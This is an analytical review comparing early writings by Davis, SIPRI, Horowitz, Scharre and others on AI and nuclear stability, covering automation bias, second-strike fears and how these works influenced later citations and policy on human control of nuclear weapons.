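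They also consider conventional weapons that could attack nuclear forces. They expect large and varied arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term, while smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. It is easier to destroy ten launchers than fifty. On this view, Davis's claim that the calculus of deterrence is sturdy applies only to the countries with the most weapons.

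### Power and speed in 2018

Horowitz had set out his general view of AI in May 2018, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He described AI as a technology with many uses, like electricity or the combustion engine, rather than a weapon. He expected its effect on power to depend on which armed forces could reorganise themselves to use it, and on whether it came mainly from commercial research, which spreads quickly. Davis reached similar conclusions about AI as an enabler and about short-lived advantages, but he said less about the organisational changes armies would have to make.

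Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was more concerned with speed. In *Army of None* (2018) he warned that autonomous weapons might interact as trading algorithms do in a sudden stock-market crash. No one has the authority to suspend a war the way an exchange can suspend trading. Davis similarly worried that battlefield AI would leave diplomats too little time, but Scharre explains more fully how a fight could escalate without either government choosing it.

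### Insecurity and risky automation

In December 2019, Horowitz, Scharre and the defence analyst Alexander Velez-Green argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that states are more willing to accept risky automation when they doubt their second-strike capability. A state that fears losing its weapons in the first minutes of a war may think a faster but less reliable system is worth the danger, while one that is sure it can retaliate gains little from such a system.

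A state that would lose more by waiting has reason to react to less certain warnings. Let *C* be the harm from reacting to a false alarm, and *L* the extra harm from waiting if the attack is real. Reacting makes sense when the probability of a real attack is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If most of a state's weapons would survive an attack, *L* is small. When *C* is 19 times *L*, the state should react only if it is more than 95% sure. For a less secure state, *L* is larger, and if it equals *C*, the threshold falls to 50%. Such a state will accept many more false alarms without being careless.

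According to Horowitz and colleagues, American officials worry most about a warning system that reports an attack when there is none, while Chinese officials worry more about one that misses a real attack. They see China's investment in AI-enabled decision support as partly an effort to avoid missing an attack.

The paper applies the argument to three areas, beginning with NC3. In the 1983 false alarm, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles and the screen in front of the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, flashed "launch". Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and reported a malfunction. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the display should have shown what the satellite had measured, a flash of light. That would have left Petrov more to interpret but required less trust in the machine.

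Accounts differ on how a second Soviet system, Perimeter, worked and whether it ever became operational. According to former Soviet officers, once leaders activated it in a crisis, it would look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and then try to contact the General Staff. If no order to halt came, it would pass launch authority to officers in a bunker. The officers said it was meant to calm Soviet leaders, who would feel less pressure to fire on an uncertain warning if they knew that retaliation would follow anyway. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which makes little sense if its purpose was to frighten Washington. Such a system could reduce the pressure to launch early in a crisis, but it could also leave fewer people to stop an accident.

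The Soviet Union also had a computer program called VRYAN, which compared the two sides' strength and was meant to help leaders judge when they needed to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to send it reports that matched what the leadership already feared, and its results reinforced those fears in the early 1980s. VRYAN complicates Davis's claim that decisions of war and peace would not be left to predictive analytics, because Soviet leaders had already built a program to advise them on such a decision, even though they never handed the decision over to it.

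Davis says little about automation of this kind. In his survey, he treats NC3 mainly as a target that an enemy might attack with AI-assisted cyber weapons. Horowitz and colleagues share that concern but also consider what could happen when a state automates its own NC3. Automation could help orders get through jamming and filter out false alarms, but it could also lead people to trust a mistaken warning more than they should.

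The paper's second area is nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. B-2 bomber crews have flown missions of up to 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have stayed in the air for 80. A bomber that spends longer in the air is harder to destroy on the ground, which should appeal to a state worried about surprise attack. But an uncrewed vehicle has no one on board to physically control the weapon if communications fail or a hacker takes over.

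Davis thinks of AI as leaving diplomacy too little time, but diplomacy could also fail against a slow weapon such as Russia's Status-6 torpedo. At its reported speed of 70 knots, the torpedo would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait. If Russia could not recall it, diplomats might spend that time trying to end a war with a nuclear strike already on its way. A communications link that allowed recall could itself fail.

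On conventional war, the third area, Horowitz and colleagues agree with Davis that a losing nuclear power might use nuclear weapons to escape defeat. They add that fear of losing at "machine speed", a phrase they take from the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work, could lead a state to raise its alert level or let field commanders launch nuclear weapons. They also say faster analysis could give leaders more time to think, though this benefit may disappear if both sides speed up. Cheap commercial AI could narrow the gap between strong and weak armies, making the weaker state less reliant on nuclear weapons. Davis wants the United States and its allies to gain the greatest advantage from AI, which would tend to widen that gap.

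Boulanin, Horowitz and their colleagues are more sceptical than Davis that an attacker could find nuclear forces. To destroy a missile submarine, an attacker has to detect it, identify it, keep track of it and bring a weapon within range, which can take hours or days. A disarming strike would require this for every submarine in the fleet at almost the same time. Davis lists submarine tracking as a possible threat without going through these steps. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that the oceans will become transparent, but think that drones watching narrow passages could worry countries with few submarines, including China, France, India and Britain. Horowitz and colleagues counter that only Chinese and British submarines must use such passages to reach their main targets, and that China's land-based missiles can reach the same targets.

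### Overconfidence, mistrust and calibration

Automation bias is a concern in all three areas. In flight simulators, people with a very good but imperfect automated aid missed problems that it did not point out, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training. In 2003 operators of the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq, although people had the final say over firing. Horowitz and colleagues blame uncritical trust in the machine. Boulanin and colleagues cite the same accidents to illustrate how operators who have been outside the process may be unable to regain their understanding in time. On both accounts, the promise to keep a human "in the loop" is a weak safeguard if that person has no time or reason to disagree.

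People can also trust machines too little. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, treats too much trust and too little as stages of a life cycle. At first, people expect more of a technology than it can do, and automation bias is most dangerous. Accidents and disappointment then produce a "trust gap", in which the technology is better than people believe. With experience, expectations come to match performance, which he calls calibration.

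Nuclear risk therefore changes over time. An overconfident military might rely on a warning system that isn't ready, while a mistrustful one might reject a system that could have exposed a false alarm. Horowitz's example of mistrust is the Union Army in the American Civil War, whose generals were slow to adopt breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked. In 2019, Davis noticed both the promise of military AI and its unreliability but treated them as fixed features of the technology, whereas Horowitz explains how the same system could be dangerous in one decade and useful in another.

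Horowitz presents the cycle as a conceptual model and notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through it. A more serious difficulty is that calibration needs feedback. A warning system may go years without a false alarm, but no one will have seen it detect a real nuclear attack. The 2019 paper had warned that good performance in peacetime could lull leaders into trusting a system that had never faced the event it was built for. Training can teach operators about known weaknesses, but it can't give them experience of how the system performs in a real attack. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn also found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to overconfidence.

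AI may also advance faster than the cycle, and its pace is hard to predict. In a 2017 survey that Horowitz cites, AI researchers' estimates of how long it would take for an algorithm to be able to do mathematical research ranged from about 15 years to almost 85. If models change quickly, officers may still be learning the limits of one system when its replacement arrives. Horowitz himself says that faster progress than experts expect would strengthen the case that AI-based surveillance threatens retaliatory forces.

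He keeps the central claim from 2019, that confidence in second-strike capability shapes how much risk a state will take, and adds the type of government as a factor. An autocrat who distrusts his soldiers may want fewer of them involved in carrying out a launch order, so automation might appeal to him even if his missiles were safe from foreign attack.

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre proposed confidence-building measures, steps short of a treaty that lower the risk of unintended war. These included strict human control over nuclear launch decisions, a ban on uncrewed nuclear launch platforms, and an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. The last idea follows the 1972 agreement that made encounters at sea between American and Soviet warships less dangerous. Horowitz returned to it in 2026, but pointed out that it would work best in peacetime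 and that states might fear revealing too much. He also noted that the states with the least secure arsenals would be the least willing to give up automatic launch. Davis's advice to watch the technology closely and avoid surprises would help little in an accident between two forces that had no agreed way to explain it.

### When AI stabilises

Boulanin and colleagues at SIPRI think a weaker nuclear power could use AI to restore mutual vulnerability, while Horowitz and colleagues expect it to take the greatest risks. Both can be right, because the outcome depends on what the state automates. Software that keeps communications working or helps missiles survive reduces the pressure to fire early. A state that fears losing its missiles in a first strike could also use software to speed up or trigger a launch, but that would make an accidental war more likely.

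Horowitz's explanation is the most useful of the three because the cause it identifies would apply in different regions. It accounts for SIPRI's finding that unequal rivalries are more dangerous, and it helps identify which governments need watching. The evidence for it is still limited. In November 2024 China joined the United States in affirming human control over the use of nuclear weapons, although China has a smaller arsenal and its officials worry about a disarming strike. China's decision fits the explanation poorly, unless China is taking its risks in early warning and decision support, which the statement did not cover.

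Davis better explains how AI might prevent the regional war that would lead to nuclear use. SIPRI and Horowitz pay less attention to whether an ally feels safe or an aggressor expects a quick victory. But stability in Davis's account depends on an American advantage, and they explain why that advantage could be dangerous. A system that could find Chinese missiles might reassure Japan, but it would also give Beijing a stronger reason to automate its own forces.

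## Citations and policy influence, 2019 to 2026

Davis, Geist and Lohn, the SIPRI researchers, Horowitz and Scharre all published on AI and nuclear stability between 2018 and 2020, but later specialists have drawn on some of them more than others. Four lists of the main literature, three from 2020 and one from 2026, all include Geist and Lohn's RAND study but omit Davis.

### Who cites whom

Davis took much of the material for his March 2019 survey from outside the field. Many of its 63 notes cite news reports and the defence trade press, including five that cite the site C4ISRNET. On AI and nuclear stability, he cites the RAND study and an article by Scharre about speed, but nothing by Horowitz. He probably knew Horowitz's work, since it was on the reading list for the September 2018 workshop and he refers his readers to that list. SIPRI's first regional volume came out two months too late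 for him to use.

SIPRI's omission of Davis means little. In June 2020 Boulanin and colleagues named six notable studies in a literature they found small, often centred on the West and often abstract. The list includes the RAND study and two works that Horowitz wrote alone or with others. Its newest item dates from 2018, so the researchers may have drawn it up before Davis published. They also had reason to know Horowitz's work, because he had contributed to their first volume.

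Two articles from 2020 by James Johnson, then at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, are more revealing. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Johnson argues that AI will make conventional weapons such as drone swarms more likely to set off a nuclear war by accident. He thought earlier writers had neglected this danger, with a few exceptions that include the RAND study, SIPRI's first volume and *AI and the Military*, which Technology for Global Security and the Livermore center published in February 2019. He does not list Davis. Davis's survey appeared a month after the Livermore paper and two months before the SIPRI volume, so timing does not explain the omission.

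Yet Johnson sorts the military uses of AI much as Davis did, with drone swarms, wargaming, modelling and intelligence analysis at the operational level, and ISR, missile defence, precision attacks on strategic weapons and cyber operations at the strategic level. Some of the examples match too, such as using AI to confirm that nuclear weapons are reliable without test explosions. If the scheme reached Johnson through Davis, the lists understate Davis's influence. It may instead have come through the February paper, which drew on the same September workshop, and the credit would then belong to the wider group at Livermore.

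Johnson's other article, *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, is about AI as an adviser to commanders. It cites RAND's 2040 forecast about AI in wargames, and Horowitz and colleagues on the possibility that Russia, Pakistan and perhaps China would use a few nuclear weapons to end a conventional war they were losing. It also cites the 2018 Livermore workshop summary, for its discussion of how an enemy could corrupt an AI system's data, and a June 2019 Livermore paper by Joseph Johnson, *MAD in an AI Future?*

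He could borrow a specific claim from each of these works. Davis's survey framed large questions, which helps newcomers but offers less to cite once more specialised studies exist. It also competed with other work from his own institution. Between September 2018 and June 2019 the Livermore center published, alone or with a partner, at least four papers on AI and deterrence, and a writer who wanted Livermore's view could choose any of them. Davis's survey was easy to obtain, since the National Security Archive at George Washington University also keeps a copy online.

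By 2026 the omission of Davis is harder to explain away. Horowitz opens his article on strategic stability with a list of twelve works, three of them from 2019, but does not cite Davis there or elsewhere in the article's 86 notes. The list leans towards Horowitz's own circle, since he wrote or co-wrote two of the works and six more come from SIPRI or from RAND researchers. It is still good evidence of which early works a leading specialist thinks are worth remembering.

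No reliable, dated citation counts are available for comparing these works, and a count for Davis would be hard to get right because a database could easily treat one argument as two or three publications. His March survey and October article share a main title but have different subtitles, and only the March version gives his middle initial. The article's PDF places it in *PRISM* volume 8, number 2, but its web page lists number 3.

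The other works raise similar problems. SIPRI split its findings across three regional volumes and a final report. Horowitz and colleagues posted their paper in December 2019, but Johnson also cites a version that the University of Pennsylvania issued in 2017. Some form of their argument was therefore circulating before either the RAND study or Davis's survey.

### Authors in government

Influence on policy is harder to trace than influence on other writers. Evidence of it might be that an official document cites a work, that the work's author held a post that shaped policy, or that a government adopted a measure the author had proposed. Governments seldom footnote their public pledges, so the last two kinds of evidence are better than official citations.

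An official publisher is also weak evidence of policy influence. Livermore works for the US Department of Energy, and the National Defense University, which educates senior officers, publishes *PRISM*, so Davis had a good chance of reaching people in government. But his survey carries the usual notice that its views are not necessarily those of the US government, and its publication does not show that any official acted on it.

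Horowitz has the clearest claim to have influenced policy by holding government office. From 2022 to 2024 he was deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities, and he directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. In February 2023 the State Department published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a statement of shared norms that sixty countries have endorsed.

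Horowitz now directs Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for global affairs. The centre calls the declaration evidence of its own impact in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, a page about an October 2025 conference, and says the declaration "emerged out of conversations" from its research on emerging technologies.

The claim is plausible because Horowitz wrote about confidence-building measures for military AI in 2020 and 2021, before he joined the Pentagon, and he regards the declaration as one such measure. But the centre is describing its own success, and it does not identify the conversations or explain what officials took from them. Horowitz lists the declaration among existing measures in his 2026 article without claiming it as his own. The declaration also covers military AI in general, so even a large role in it would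 not amount to influence on nuclear policy.

Scharre also shaped policy from inside the government, leading the Pentagon working group that drafted the department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapon systems. Johnson expected that directive, together with the habits of the armed services, to slow the American adoption of AI-enabled systems. The directive came six years before *Army of None*, so Scharre's later warnings cannot have led to it. His experience in government more likely informed his books.

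The government posts in Davis's published biography also came before his survey. They show that he knew how officials work but are not evidence that the survey changed anything.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

Of all the measures these authors proposed, human control over nuclear launch is the easiest to match with later policy. Boulanin and colleagues suggested a ban on fully automated nuclear command and control in June 2020, and Horowitz and Scharre called for strict human control over launch decisions in 2021. Official commitments followed:

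- In July 2022 France, Britain and the United States submitted a working paper on responsible practices to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- In October 2022 the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a "human in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.
- In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, and not AI, should control nuclear arms.

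Horowitz cites the working paper and the Biden–Xi agreement as examples of promises by the four governments to keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. The American promise of October 2022 covers more than the launch itself, because "informing" a president includes warning him of an attack.

American officials held this position before any of the proposals, so the order of events is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then led the Air Force's Global Strike Command, said that the new B-21 bomber would have a crew and that he liked having a "man in the loop", especially for nuclear missions. The same year Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine. According to Johnson, Work added that a rival more willing to delegate could test this restraint.

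By 2020 the position was common elsewhere too. Johnson described general agreement among nuclear-armed states that machines should not make decisions directly affecting nuclear command, citing SIPRI's first volume. SIPRI had helped record a consensus that governments later put in writing.

A match between a proposal and a government's policy is weak evidence of influence if the government would probably have adopted the policy anyway, and stronger evidence if the proposal was unusual. Suppose, as an invented example, that a proposal had a 20% chance of influencing a government, and that influence would guarantee the policy's adoption. If the government had a 90% chance of adopting the policy without that influence, adoption raises the probability of influence only to about 22%. If that chance was 10%, adoption raises the probability to about 71%.

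The unusual proposals have had little success. No nuclear power has agreed to the limits Geist and Lohn proposed on basing weapons near mobile launchers. Horowitz and Scharre's proposed agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems was still only a proposal when Horowitz returned to it in spring 2026, after two years in the Pentagon. Horowitz and Scharre also wanted a ban on uncrewed nuclear platforms. The United States had already chosen a crewed bomber, and Russia has continued to pursue its uncrewed nuclear torpedo.

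The Biden–Xi agreement is the most promising place to look for influence, because a shared commitment with Beijing was new and Washington, as Horowitz notes, generally opposes limits on its military capabilities. SIPRI had brought experts together in Beijing to discuss AI and nuclear risk, and American and Chinese specialists have held unofficial talks on AI safety. Such meetings could have shown each government that the other would accept a shared commitment. A direct link to the agreement would be hard to document, though, and China had its own reasons to agree.

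One reason is that Chinese leaders already keep tight control over their nuclear forces. Johnson writes that China stores warheads apart from their missiles, and he finds no evidence that its leaders have given commanders advance authority to launch. A government that reluctant to trust its officers with a launch decision may not want to trust software either. Johnson and Horowitz draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that automation could appeal to such a government. If they are right, the 2024 agreement was a real concession by Beijing, and the case for some outside influence is a little stronger.

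Davis did not propose a measure specific enough for a government to adopt, so he cannot claim influence through a proposal. He advised in general terms that states seek the greatest advantage from military AI while limiting the harm to stability. Washington later took a similar approach, adopting AI widely but promising to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. But the Pentagon was already on this course. According to Johnson, the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which Davis cites, included plans to use technologies such as machine learning to make strategic decisions faster and more effective. Davis agreed with existing policy, so its continuation does not show that he influenced it.

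### Davis's work after 2019

The October 2019 *PRISM* article is the only one National Defense University Press lists under Davis's name. His main project was already a study of advanced technologies and national security, with a focus on special operations forces, the small units that carry out raids and other unconventional missions. His author biography in the March survey describes him as leading that study.

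*Strategic Latency Unleashed*, which he edited with several colleagues in 2021, is more a continuation of his earlier books on latency than a sequel to the survey. It is mainly about what new technologies mean for special operations forces as rival powers challenge the existing order, and has less to do with the survival of missile forces or the pressure to launch in a crisis.

Geist and Horowitz, by contrast, both returned to nuclear stability itself, Geist in a 2023 book and Horowitz in a 2026 article. This helped keep the early work known. Horowitz's list of the literature includes Geist's book, the RAND study, and his own paper with Scharre and Velez-Green.
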